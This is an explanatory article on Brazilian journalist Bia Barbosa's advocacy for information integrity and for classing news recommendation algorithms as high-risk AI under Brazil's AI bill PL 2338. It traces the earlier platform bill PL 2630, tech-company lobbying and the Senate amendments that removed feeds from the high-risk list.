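# Bia Barbosa on AI, information integrity and Brazil's AI bill PL 2338

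## Who is Bia Barbosa, and how did she come to work on the AI bill?

Beatriz Costa Barbosa, known as Bia Barbosa, is a Brazilian journalist and digital-rights advocate. She coordinates advocacy in Latin America for Reporters Without Borders (RSF), an international press-freedom organisation. Since 2023, Brazil's Congress has been considering a general artificial intelligence bill, PL 2338 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, "bill"). The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. Barbosa argues that the law should protect information integrity, which is roughly everyone's ability to find reliable, accurate and varied information. She also wants it to treat the algorithms that select people's news as high-risk AI, which is legal but subject to extra duties.

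She reached AI by way of journalism and then of a four-year fight over a law on social media, which her side lost.

### From reporting to advocacy

Barbosa studied journalism at the University of São Paulo and started as a reporter at the magazine *Veja* in 2000, according to her 2023 *Curriculum Vitae*. Then, in Paris, she studied at the Sorbonne and worked for UNESCO and the Brazilian service of Radio France Internationale. In 2003 she joined Carta Maior, a Brazilian news agency, as a reporter and human-rights editor. She says she won the Vladimir Herzog prize, a Brazilian award for human-rights journalism, while working there in 2005.

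From 2010 to 2013 she worked in the Chamber of Deputies as a parliamentary and press adviser, and took a master's degree in public policy at about the same time. She then moved to campaigning, and from 2013 to 2019 was executive coordinator of Intervozes, a collective that defends the right to communication and a free, plural internet. NIC.br's *Jovens perguntam Conselheiros respondem*, an event programme with short biographies, lists her as a co-founder of the collective. While running it, she also wrote and edited for the website of the magazine *Carta Capital* on free expression and the regulation of media and platforms. According to her biography there in the programme, she followed the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic statute on internet rights, through Congress. It passed in 2014.

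The campaign for the Marco Civil also produced the alliance she worked for next, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Rights in Network Coalition). The coalition dates from 2016 and had 43 member organisations in July 2026, including Intervozes, according to its *Como participar das eleições para o CGI.br* (2026). It campaigns for universal internet access, privacy and freedom of expression online. Barbosa was its advocacy consultant in 2019 and 2020, and joined RSF's Latin America office in 2021.

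Alongside these jobs, she holds two public posts. One is a seat on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which issues guidelines for the internet in Brazil and sets policy for the .br domain. It has 21 unpaid members from government, business, academia and civil society, four of them elected by civil-society organisations. *Portaria Interministerial nº 2.965, de 24 de julho de 2020* (Ministério da Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovações, 2020) first appointed her, for a three-year term from 1 June 2020. A second order, published by CGI.br (2024), reappointed her as a full member, and CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026) lists her among the members present at that day's meeting. The committee scheduled its next election for 9 to 13 November 2026.

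Her other post is on the Social Communication Council, which advises Congress on media questions. The council's agenda for 5 June 2023, *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (Conselho de Comunicação Social, 2023), lists her swearing-in as the first item of ordinary business. It also lists a public hearing on a legal framework for AI, with the month-old PL 2338 among the attached papers, and the appointment of a group to follow the social media bill.

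### The "Fake News bill"

Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced the social media bill, Bill 2630 of 2020 (PL 2630), in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Brazilians soon gave it the misleading nickname "Fake News bill". Coutinho and Kira (2023) pointed out in *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet* that the proposal went well beyond punishing people who spread or fund disinformation, and belonged with the laws that other countries were writing to regulate large platforms.

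Digital-rights groups did not welcome the disinformation bill at first. In a technical note from May, *Combater desinformação assegurando liberdade de expressão e privacidade* (2020), Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked for a wider debate and proposed changes to the text. In late June, shortly before the Senate vote, the coalition warned that fighting disinformation could not be a pretext for unproven measures that put fundamental rights at risk (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2020). The statement lists Barbosa as the contact in Brasília. The Senate passed the bill by 44 votes to 32.

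She gave her view of that text in a July 2020 article for *Congresso em Foco*, a news site that covers Congress. An early draft had defined "disinformation" and required social networks and messaging services to apply the definition. Senators took this out, and Barbosa thought they were right to. She cited the free-expression rapporteurs of the United Nations and the Organization of American States, and wrote that where countries had regulated this way, private censorship by platforms had multiplied, along with self-censorship by journalists, activists and ordinary citizens. The version that reached the vote dealt instead with how accounts behave, for example whether they are automated or belong to an artificial distribution network.

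She wanted the Chamber to keep the disclosure duties. Platforms would have had to publish quarterly reports on which accounts they had acted against and why, and to disclose information about advertisements and paid promotion. Public officials would no longer have been able to block citizens from seeing their posts.

She wanted other parts of the bill changed. The most disputed was "traceability", which would have required messaging services such as WhatsApp to record the chain of forwards behind any widely shared message. She objected that this puts every popular message under suspicion before there is any sign of illegality. She also criticised a late addition that gave an offended person a right of reply to "inappropriate" content. She argued that in Brazil a right of reply should rest on a court's decision, and that the clause would have left that decision to the companies. Finally, she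 objected to requiring two identity documents to register a prepaid phone. Existing law accepted either one, and millions of Brazilians do not have both in order.

A year later the bill was with a working group of deputies, whose rapporteur (the member who drafts the text for the vote) was Orlando Silva, and more than 60 other bills had been attached to it. Writing as a CGI.br member in July 2021, Barbosa supported giving users notice when a platform removes their posts, a right to appeal, and redress for abusive removals. She warned that a careless law could either increase the power companies already had over what circulates or stop them from moderating at all. President Jair Bolsonaro's government was then preparing a decree that raised the second risk, as it would bar platforms from removing most content without a court order. Barbosa asked for a law with "effective mechanisms" against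 disinformation that left users' fundamental rights intact.

By 2022 the bill had grown. Poynter (2022), in an article by the Brazilian reporter Patrícia Campos Mello, described what it would then have required:

- Platforms would disclose how many moderators they employ, the moderators' native languages and nationalities, and how much they invest in AI that works in Portuguese.
- They would report how far misleading posts had travelled before they acted on them.
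- Users could see a history of the advertisements shown to them and the criteria that had targeted them.
- Automated mass messaging would be illegal.
- Google and Facebook would pay for news content.

The bill had also gained a clause, added to win votes, that prevented platforms from moderating what members of Congress post. Critics with no stake in the platforms' business attacked that clause and the loose definition of a news outlet, which might have let junk sites collect payments. Cristina Tardáguila, who founded the fact-checking agency Lupa, said there was no evidence from anywhere that such laws reduce misinformation. Ajor, an association of digital news outlets, feared that small publishers would get little from the payments. Barbosa said, "We know the bill has problematic clauses, but we should not kill the bill."

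Her support for PL 2630 grew firmer as the text improved. According to Global Voices' *The two deaths of the ‘Brazilian DSA’*, the Coalition also came to support the bill after public hearings and long negotiation removed provisions it considered dangerous to privacy. (The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the European Union's platform law.) In October 2023 Barbosa stood for re-election to CGI.br on a joint programme, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* (2023), which called PL 2630 a great opportunity for balanced regulation and included a chapter on regulating AI. An RSF report of February 2024, which credits her as advocacy coordinator, similarly called PL 2630 "an important solution" to disinformation and fraudulent content.

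### The campaign against it

In early 2022 Google, Facebook, Twitter and the online retailer Mercado Livre published a letter calling the bill a potential threat to a free and open internet. For three days Google placed links opposing the bill under the search box on its Brazilian homepage, and it emailed small advertisers warning that their sales would suffer. Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements. Barbosa told Poynter that the lobby had been "extremely dishonest" and was itself producing disinformation about the legislation. Google's director of government affairs in Brazil, Marcelo Lacerda, replied that the company wanted to draw attention to parts of the bill that nobody was discussing, and Meta said the text needed improvement. Bolsonaro's allies in Congress, who had their own reasons to oppose the bill, blocked it before that October's election.

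PL 2630 came back in 2023. That January, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress and the Supreme Court, and a series of deadly school attacks followed, which researchers linked to material circulating online. The Chamber fast-tracked the bill in April and set a vote for 2 May. SOMO's *Brazil*, a study by a Dutch research group critical of corporate lobbying, describes the days before the planned vote. Google showed anyone who searched for "PL 2630" an advertisement at the top of the results, linking to a company post on how the bill could make the internet worse. YouTube put alerts in its creators' dashboards. On 1 May Google warned on its homepage that the bill would increase confusion about what is true and false in Brazil. The Ministry of Justice's consumer office threatened to fine Google one million reais an hour, and Google took the link down, but by then the bill lacked the votes and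 the Chamber's leaders called off the session.

It is hard to say how much of this the companies caused. Global Voices counts at least 33 deputies who turned against the bill within days, and that timing is consistent with the companies' influence. But far-right politicians and evangelical groups were campaigning the same week, claiming the law would censor Bible verses. The Global Voices writer had also worked in support of the bill. The companies said they had exercised their freedom of expression and denied adjusting their algorithms. The competition authority and the Federal Police opened investigations and closed them the following year.

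In April 2024, Elon Musk attacked a Supreme Court judge over orders against accounts on X, which he owns, and the quarrel put PL 2630 back in the news. Arthur Lira, then president of the Chamber, declared that the bill would not advance and announced a new working group to write a replacement from scratch. PL 2630 never reached a vote in the Chamber.

### "Censorship"

Opponents used the word "censorship" for two different fears. One was the Bible story, which both SOMO and Global Voices treat as disinformation. The other, which deserves more attention, was that a company that risks a penalty for leaving a post up will delete lawful posts to be safe. Conselho Digital, an association whose members include Google and Meta, made this argument in 2025 against a bill on child safety online, which Congress passed anyway. Barbosa wrote something similar in 2020 about making platforms define disinformation.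 Her remedy was to aim the law at disclosure and the conduct of accounts, and to give users a way to contest removals. This addresses much of the worry, but it does not settle when a platform should be liable for what its users post. That had been in dispute from the beginning, when Facebook complained in its *Nota Técnica sobre o PL 2630/2020* (2020) that the bill overturned the liability rules of the Marco Civil.

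In August 2025, as the government prepared new platform bills that opponents were already calling a "Gag Law", Barbosa told Reis, Bernardes and Bohrer (2025), in *‘Regulating big techs means safeguarding Brazilians’ right to be informed’, expert says*, that regulation guarantees citizens the right to be well informed. This shifts the argument from the speaker's freedom to the audience's. It is a reason to want rules, but it cannot establish that any particular rule will leave lawful speech alone. In the same interview, she extended the point to AI, saying that "we need operating rules not only for digital platforms but for any new technology".

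The Supreme Court had by then changed the liability rules without waiting for Congress. Under article 19 of the Marco Civil, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the court held that article partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for much unlawful content if they fail to act once notified, although defamation and similar offences still require a court order. The ruling covers liability for posts and leaves open most of the transparency rules Barbosa had wanted from PL 2630.

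### The AI bill

PL 2338 began with a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then Senate president, introduced their text as a bill in May 2023, and Senator Eduardo Gomes was rapporteur for the version the Senate passed. According to *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a short official summary from the Câmara dos Deputados, the bill defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from data how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Companies must assess a system's risk before putting it on the market, in some cases (including generative AI) as a formal duty, and the authorities can revise the result.

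| Tier | Examples in the summary | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Autonomous weapons; systems that induce harmful behaviour; ranking people for access to public policies | Prohibited |
| High risk | Control of access to essential services; medical diagnosis; self-driving cars | Allowed, with an impact assessment, testing, documentation, bias mitigation and human oversight |
| Other systems | None given | Allowed, with basic rights for users, such as knowing that they are dealing with an AI |

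People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation of its decisions, contest them and ask for human review. Makers of generative AI must label synthetic content and pay for the copyrighted works they use. The data protection authority, ANPD, coordinates enforcement with the regulators of each sector, and penalties range from a warning to a fine or a ban on processing data. The bill exempts private non-commercial use, national defence and testing before launch. It leaves online content moderation to other legislation. Before the vote, senators removed platforms' recommendation systems from the high-risk list.

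Under Brazil's Constitution, a bill that one house has passed goes to the other for review. If the Chamber approves PL 2338 unchanged, it goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. Congress can override a veto. If the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate, which accepts or rejects the amendments. So if Barbosa persuades the deputies to put news algorithms back among the high-risk systems, the Senate, which took them out, will still have to accept the change.

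## Why does she want recommendation algorithms treated as high-risk AI?

Barbosa argued for treating recommendation algorithms as high-risk AI before the Chamber special committee on 10 September 2025, at a public hearing on generative AI, copyright and information integrity. Most speakers that morning talked about deepfakes or about paying authors. She covered both, but her request rests on a different concern, which would remain even without deepfakes.

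### Her argument

In the official transcript, Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), Barbosa says that AI already influences which information each person sees, because social networks use it to recommend and moderate posts. She says that 5 billion people get information through Google and Meta every day, and that social networks have become the main way people around the world find journalism.

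She said the platforms' business model is to keep people engaged and interacting, not to offer trustworthy information. The selection of content is also "ultra-personalised", so each person gets less plurality, less diversity and fewer sources. She concluded that this way of selecting content can distort how a whole society sees the news, even without disinformation or deepfakes.

A recommendation algorithm may show a reader many accurate crime reports because he lingers on them, but nothing about next week's vote on the city budget. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but the reader would know less about his city than he could and would probably think it more dangerous than it is.

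Barbosa also claimed that the pursuit of engagement helps disinformation circulate. RSF calls the result "informational chaos". She said various studies around the world had shown this, but named none. The two claims need separate evidence, because a feed could narrow what people read without spreading anything false, or spread falsehoods from a wide range of sources. Her figure for Google and Meta also combines quite different products. The engagement argument fits Facebook or YouTube well, but it fits a search engine less well because people usually want to leave a search page quickly.

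### Where "information integrity" comes from

Information integrity, the concept behind her requests, came into the bill from diplomacy. The original text of May 2023 (in English in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023)) did not mention it among the bill's foundations, and the high-risk list did not include recommendation systems.

At the same hearing, João Brant, secretary for digital policy in the Brazilian presidency's communications office, told the deputies about the history of international work on information integrity. His slides, *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação*, begin with a 2023 United Nations policy brief and a declaration led by Canada and the Netherlands and signed by 35 countries, including Brazil. In 2024 the UN published global principles on information integrity, and the G20's digital economy group reached an agreement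 on it. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted recommendations that Brazil also signed. Brant added that the United States and France had led the OECD's work, and that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had supported the G20 leaders' declaration.

This list makes it hard to dismiss the idea as an invention of the Brazilian left, but it proves less about what the idea means. These governments treat their own journalists very differently, yet they can all endorse "reliable information" because each has its own view of what is reliable.

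Brant defined information integrity as an information ecosystem in which reliable and accurate information is available to everyone, so that people can take part in public life, make informed decisions and exercise their rights. He derived it from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that protects freedom of expression.

PL 2338 uses the term "information integrity" in two main places. Article 4 defines it as the result of an ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse, accurate and timely information to promote freedom of expression. Article 2 makes it one of the law's foundations and refers to reliability, precision and consistency. The word "diverse" appears only in the definition, although a separate item in Article 2 lists plurality and diversity in general terms. The word matters a good deal to Barbosa because her main complaint about personalised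 feeds is that they narrow people's sources.

She had explained what she meant by information integrity in December 2024, in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), an investigation by the Brazilian outlet Núcleo. She said it means "adjusting for greater reliability in the systems" and should not be a tool for forcing platforms to moderate individual posts. On this reading, the law could require a platform to check whether its ranking keeps promoting false claims about a vaccine, and to act if it does, but would not order the platform to delete a particular claim.

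That difference answers the crudest version of the censorship charge, but systems and posts can't be fully separated. To find out whether a ranking favours unreliable information, somebody has to decide which information is unreliable. If the company then changes the ranking, some people's posts will reach fewer readers.

### What she asked the deputies to change

Barbosa ended with five recommendations from RSF. Two concern deepfakes and payment for journalism. The other three deal with information integrity and the feeds.

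She asked the deputies to keep information integrity among the foundations listed in Article 2. It was already there, and she admitted that the request might look unnecessary, but she thought the pressure on the bill made it essential. Regulators and judges use these foundations to interpret the rest of the law, though a foundation creates no duty by itself.

She also asked them to classify AI systems that provide access to news and information as high-risk. Her slides in *IA e Jornalismo* give the wording she wanted restored to Article 14, which comes from an earlier draft by the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes. It covers the large-scale and significantly automated production, curation, dissemination, recommendation and distribution of content by internet application providers, when the aim is to maximise people's usage time and engagement.

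The slide's proposal does not quite match what she said. Its wording covers all kinds of content, so it might include music or video streaming services. But it applies only where the company is trying to maximise engagement, which a platform's lawyers could dispute for years. A search engine or a chatbot that answers questions about the news might not be covered, though both plainly "provide access to news". The wording also does not name moderation, which she mentioned throughout her speech.

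Her remaining request was to delete Article 77. Under this article, only specific legislation may regulate aspects of online circulation that could affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. In her slides, she calls the article the "Big Techs amendment".

The last two requests depend on each other. If the deputies restored the high-risk label but kept Article 77, platforms could argue that the label's duties do not apply to their feeds. If they only deleted Article 77, feeds would still not be classed as high-risk unless regulators added them to the list later. The bill lets regulators identify new high-risk uses, but senators removed risks to information integrity from the criteria for doing so, according to Zanatta and Rielli (2024) in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis for the research group Data Privacy Brasil.

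Article 77 leaves the regulation of feeds to another law. For Barbosa, the problem is that the Chamber never voted on PL 2630, the obvious candidate. A later Congress could regulate feeds with or without Article 77, but until one does, the article would prevent the AI law's regulators from doing so.

### One feed, with and without the label

A social media feed meets the definition of an AI system in Article 4 of the bill because it infers recommendations from data. The company's obligations to its users then depend heavily on whether the feed is classified as high-risk.

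| Article | What the company would do | Ordinary system | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tell users, with a standard icon or symbol, that they are dealing with an AI system; protect their data; correct unlawful discriminatory bias | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | Grade the system's risk before launch | Good practice | Good practice |
| 6 | Explain a recommendation on request, let the user contest it and offer human review | No | Yes |
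| 7 | Give the explanation free, in simple language and within a reasonable time | No | Yes |
| 8 | Have people who can understand the system and intervene in it | No | Yes |
| 9 | Tell users how to exercise these rights | No | Yes |
| 25 | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before launch, plan how to reduce harm and publish the conclusions | No | Yes |

Articles 5 to 9 are in the text that accompanies Gomes's report of 3 December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*. Zanatta and Rielli say that senators did not change the chapter on rights after that. The testing and documentation duties apply in addition to Articles 5 to 9.

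According to the Chamber's official summary, companies have to assess their systems, but Gomes wrote that the Senate had turned this preliminary assessment (Article 12) from an obligation into good practice. Generative AI is an exception. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) wants the assessment to be compulsory for everyone. It argues that this would not hold back innovation, because the law does not apply to systems still in research and testing, and that smaller firms could have lighter requirements.

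Suppose a user in Porto Alegre follows her local newspaper on a social network, and one week its stories stop appearing in her feed. If the feed isn't classed as high-risk, she has a right to know that AI is involved, and the company must respect her data and avoid unlawful discrimination. But she has no right under the bill to find out why the stories disappeared. CGI.br, the internet committee on which Barbosa sits, says in a technical note that the bill sets few obligations, and simpler ones, for AI that is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose.

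If the algorithm were classed as high-risk, she could ask why the feed had stopped recommending the paper, contest the answer and ask for a person to review it. The company would also have had to study in advance how its ranking might affect people's rights, including their access to information, and publish its conclusions.

These rights have generous exceptions. The explanation must respect trade secrets, and a ranking formula is among a platform's most valuable secrets. Article 8 waives human supervision where it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the company must then find an effective alternative. Ranking a feed involves an enormous number of small choices, so platforms would surely invoke that exception.

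The individual rights also suit bank loans better than feeds, because people know when a bank has refused them a loan and can complain, but they usually do not know when a feed has left out a story. The impact assessment in Article 25 is therefore probably the most useful duty for Barbosa's purposes, since it covers the whole system. However, companies choose their own method for the assessment, within a minimum that the bill sets.

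None of these articles would require a platform to stop ranking by engagement or to show a wider range of sources. Barbosa told the deputies that she also wanted reliable sources to be more visible. The high-risk duties would not achieve that without another rule, which would need a way to choose the reliable sources.

### Does engagement ranking do what she says?

The evidence is better for some parts of her argument than for others. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for a group of users with those a chronological feed would have shown them. The ranking favoured emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. This supports Barbosa's point that engagement and the user's interest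 can diverge, but the finding concerns hostility rather than falsehood.

An older experiment came closer to testing her claims. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms than people who kept the usual ranking, the opposite of what one would expect if ranking were the main cause of the spread of falsehoods. Those on Facebook also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which fits Barbosa's claim that ranking narrows what people see. Users' political knowledge and polarisation did not measurably change.

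Meta had put temporary measures against misinformation into its ranking around that election, so the experiment may make the normal algorithm look better than it is. Both studies are also about platforms as they were several years ago, and the second is about American users.

There is some evidence that optimizing for engagement narrows what people see, but the claim that it leads to more disinformation is much less certain. Barbosa's argument would be stronger if she relied mainly on the first claim. An impact assessment might produce the missing evidence, because the companies hold the data that would settle the question for Brazil.

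### The objections

Senator Marcos Rogério, who proposed what became Article 77, gave the most developed legal argument against her position. Rogério (2024), in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, relied on the same Article 19 of the UN covenant that Brant cited for information integrity. The article's third paragraph allows limits on expression only if they are set out in a clear law, pursue a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. Rogério focused on the first requirement, as he did not want regulators to restrict online speech through their own rules under a general AI statute.

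This worry is fair, because the bill leaves much to later regulation. It is a weaker objection to Barbosa's proposal, because she wants Congress itself to add feeds to Article 14. Explaining a ranking and assessing its effects are also much milder measures than removing posts. The risk is what regulators might demand after reading an assessment they disliked, so opponents could reasonably ask for tighter limits in the bill's text.

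Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that other opposition senators feared "censorship" of moderation and recommendation algorithms, and that lobbying by technology companies amplified this fear. This is one reason the bill so often pairs "information integrity" with "freedom of expression".

When Gomes removed recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list, he called the item excessively generic and warned that its technical imprecision could have unwanted effects on important sectors. His objection to the wording was reasonable, given how many services it might cover, and Barbosa asks in her slides for the same wording to be restored. But Gomes partly agreed with her about the problem. In the same report, he defended information integrity as a criterion for future high-risk classifications, writing that algorithms that mediate the public sphere should not unduly filter information.

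Some people who wanted the bill to pass also had doubts about the concept of information integrity. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil told Núcleo that the concept is new and that specialists "do not have a consensus or uniform understanding of what it means". This may be tolerable in Article 2, whose list of foundations already includes broad ideas such as the centrality of the human person. The lack of an agreed meaning becomes a bigger problem when a regulator has to decide whether a particular feed endangers information integrity, and a company faces a penalty for getting the answer wrong.

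Carlos Affonso Souza, a law professor who helped to create the Marco Civil, wrote the Brazilian chapter of a report on AI and free speech led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. He warns that high-risk rules could affect journalistic, artistic and political speech if legislators do not balance them properly. But he reads the bill's references to information integrity as a way of strengthening expressive rights, and he does not treat the bill as hostile to expression. He also points out that Brazil's 2025 child-safety law already covers recommendation systems that minors are likely to use. Its safeguards include the ability to turn off personalised recommendations.

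Brant disagreed with her about emphasis. Speaking for the government, he said that the bill should keep to what is specific to AI and leave out disinformation, as the Senate had chosen to do. He argued that putting disinformation first would lead into the trap of polarisation and make the Chamber harder to persuade. Barbosa can accept much of this, because her argument about narrowed exposure does not require a legal definition of falsehood. But she also told the committee that regulation should stop AI from becoming a weapon of mass disinformation, which is the kind of language Brant wanted to avoid.

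Some sympathetic deputies hesitated for practical reasons. Pedro Uczai, of the governing Workers' Party, thought it was hard to discuss AI without discussing the regulation of social networks, and suggested dealing with AI for now. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, noted Barbosa's requests on Articles 14 and 77. He said that information integrity and journalism were connected to search engines and to an environment that PL 2338 did not specifically address, and that he would have to see how to handle the overlap.

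In her closing remarks, Barbosa said the high-risk label does not stop moderation and recommendation systems from operating. It means that they create risks for society and that stronger measures are required to reduce them. She argued that if the deputies left these systems out, the law would miss a very important part of how companies use AI and of the harm it has done. She did not say how a regulator should judge whether a feed is reliable enough.

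## Did lobbying take these algorithms out of the bill, and what has happened to it since?

Technology companies probably helped get recommendation algorithms off the Senate's high-risk list, but nobody has shown that they caused the change. Three senators asked for the change, the rapporteur agreed within a day, and the government's allies let it through after saying they would fight it. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where the special committee has still not published a report.

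### Who spoke to the senators

The Senate AI committee held 14 public hearings on the bill between October 2023 and September 2024. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's progress, does not list Barbosa among the speakers. In October 2023, Renata Mielli, the coordinator of CGI.br, spoke at a session on elections and the spread of information. Artur Romeu, RSF's Latin America director, and Paula Guedes, representing the AI working group of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, both spoke on 2 July 2024.

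Barbosa's documented role in the Senate phase was in the press, where she explained in December 2024 what she meant by information integrity. She did not testify, though she may have talked to senators in private, as advocacy coordinators do.

Guedes told the committee that her group supported the draft of 18 June 2024, with some criticisms. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), she welcomes the return of a list of high-risk uses and notes that regulators could update it. She also disputed a claim, made at the previous day's hearing, that requiring companies to assess a system's risk in advance amounted to prior censorship. Most speakers at that hearing represented businesses. She said the assessment only sets the level of a company's duties and does not stop anyone from developing or using a system.

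She cited a European Commission study to show that the burden would be modest. It found that only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. That is a reasonable answer for industry as a whole, but it would not reassure a social media company, whose most important system might be classed as high-risk.

The companies could also make their case openly. Conselho Digital, an association whose members include Google and Meta, spoke on 1 July 2024, and Google's government-relations manager spoke two days later. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), the main lobby for Brazilian industry, appeared at two of that year's four hearings.

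### Eight days in December

On 28 November 2024 Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, read out a new version of his report, which still had the recommendation systems on the high-risk list. Senators filed amendments on 2 December, and Gomes took the systems off the list in his revised report of 3 December.

The committee was due to vote that day. According to Congresso em Foco, members of both the government and the opposition objected to parts of the report, so Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond and the committee moved the vote to 5 December.

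In the transcript of the 5 December meeting, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Gomes attributes the change to three amendments: number 153 by Senator Marcos Rogério, which Gomes accepted in part; number 165 by Mecias de Jesus; and number 183 by Izalci Lucas. Other accounts usually credit Rogério alone. Gomes also accepted Rogério's number 157, which created Article 77, the clause that leaves the regulation of feeds to other laws. Gomes, Rogério and Lucas all belonged to the Liberal Party, Jair Bolsonaro's party.

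Gomes rejected two amendments that would have kept or reworded the high-risk item. He also rejected a narrower version by Rogério Carvalho, a senator from the governing Workers' Party. Carvalho's version would have treated the large-scale distribution, prioritisation and amplification of content as high-risk on services that minors can use, or where it affected minors' rights.

The committee approved the report in a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without counting individual votes. Before the vote, Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, warned that his side would contest amendments 153 and 157 on the Senate floor. Rogério expected that challenge and said he was ready for it.

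On 10 December the parties withdrew all their requests for separate votes, and the Senate approved the committee's text with one change of wording, in Article 44. Four senators registered their opposition to the bill. Because there were no separate votes, no senator has cast a recorded vote on whether news feeds are high-risk AI, so it is hard to say how much support Barbosa's position had.

### How much of "information integrity" survived

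Rogério told the committee on 5 December that he had worked to remove information integrity from the text and that it was now gone. He read out the phrase about promoting the "reliability, precision and consistency" of information and asked who would have the power to decide what is reliable. He said it would open the way to a "ministry of truth". Yet Rodrigues had praised Gomes at the same meeting for putting the principle of information integrity into the report.

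The approved text bears out Rodrigues on the principle, but Rogério had won more than the surviving words suggest.

| Place in the bill | What the clause did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2 | Made information integrity one of the law's foundations | Kept |
| Article 4 | Defined it | Kept |
| Article 15 | Let regulators classify new uses as high-risk because of a risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism | Removed |
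| Article 31 | Linked generative AI to information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information | Removed |
| Article 42 | Included related wording on the reporting of serious incidents | Kept |

The phrase Rogério read out is still in Article 2, but he succeeded in removing the concept from the parts of the bill where a regulator could have used it most.

Gomes justified the cut to Article 15 as a defence of free expression, but it also removed risks to free expression from the grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. If a platform's algorithm systematically buried posts by one party's supporters, a regulator could no longer rely on that clause to act. Rogério could answer that he doesn't trust a regulator to judge such a case fairly.

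Among the senators who defended information integrity, Rodrigues connected it with deepfakes. Humberto Costa, also of the Workers' Party, gave the example of someone who asks an AI system for an article and gets unreliable information. He said the problem lay with whoever produces the information, regardless of who might spread it afterwards. These senators were not talking about feeds either, whereas Barbosa's main concern is how information spreads. Her allies in the Senate had kept her term but argued for something else, which may be part of the reason they gave up the algorithms without a vote.

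### The case against the companies

In early December 2024, RSF blamed "pressure from technology companies and far-right parties" for the exclusion of moderation and recommendation systems from the bill, in a statement quoted by Rainforest Journalism Fund.

Barbosa, who calls Article 77 the "Big Techs amendment", has made a similar but less specific suggestion. In August 2025 she told Reis and colleagues that the technology companies were the most powerful economic actors in the world and had allied themselves with Donald Trump in the United States and with the far right in Brazil. She said the alliance in Brazil had intensified since 2023, when the companies campaigned against PL 2630. But she was discussing the government's planned bills on digital platforms. The interview shows how she understands the politics of regulation, but it adds no evidence about what happened in the Senate eight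 months earlier.

The best reporting on the lobbying is Núcleo's investigation, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund published. Companies had fought PL 2630 under their own names, but on the AI bill they worked through associations, law firms and established lobbying groups. Anonymous sources in and around the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators. The article does not link any particular amendment to a company.

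Núcleo's reporters asked the Senate for the names of visitors who attended its sessions from 3 to 5 December. The Senate's security department refused, saying that visitors' names are personal information under the data protection law. The Chamber of Deputies answers such requests. The refusal is poor practice for a legislature, but it doesn't show whether lobbyists influenced the amendments. Even a complete list would only show who attended, and lobbyists can also send drafts by email.

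Three senators from two parties filed amendments against the same item on the same day. They may have used a shared draft from outside the Senate, but it may also have been ordinary coordination among opposition senators who had all just read the same report.

### Other explanations

Rogério had his own long-standing reasons for wanting Article 77. He tried to postpone both the debate and the vote in July 2024. On 5 December he argued that only elected representatives may regulate speech, and mentioned the Supreme Court, which was then considering whether to change platforms' liability under the Marco Civil. If he feared that judges and regulators were taking over the subject, he would have wanted the article whether or not Google had contacted him.

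He applied the same reasoning to copyright. He told the committee he agreed that authors needed protection from AI companies, but he wanted to put it in the copyright law and offered to help pass an urgent bill. This makes his position look sincere, although on both subjects the outcome he preferred suited technology companies, at least in the short run.

Gomes had also said early on, at the July hearing where Guedes and Romeu appeared, that the bill should deal only with AI and could not be mixed with elections or freedom of expression.

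His official explanation in December, that the item was too generic, is less convincing. If vague wording had been the only problem, he could have rewritten the item or used one of the alternatives senators had offered him. He rejected Carvalho's version for minors on the grounds that the bill already protected them by banning AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material. That ban doesn't affect how a platform ranks posts for a 14-year-old.

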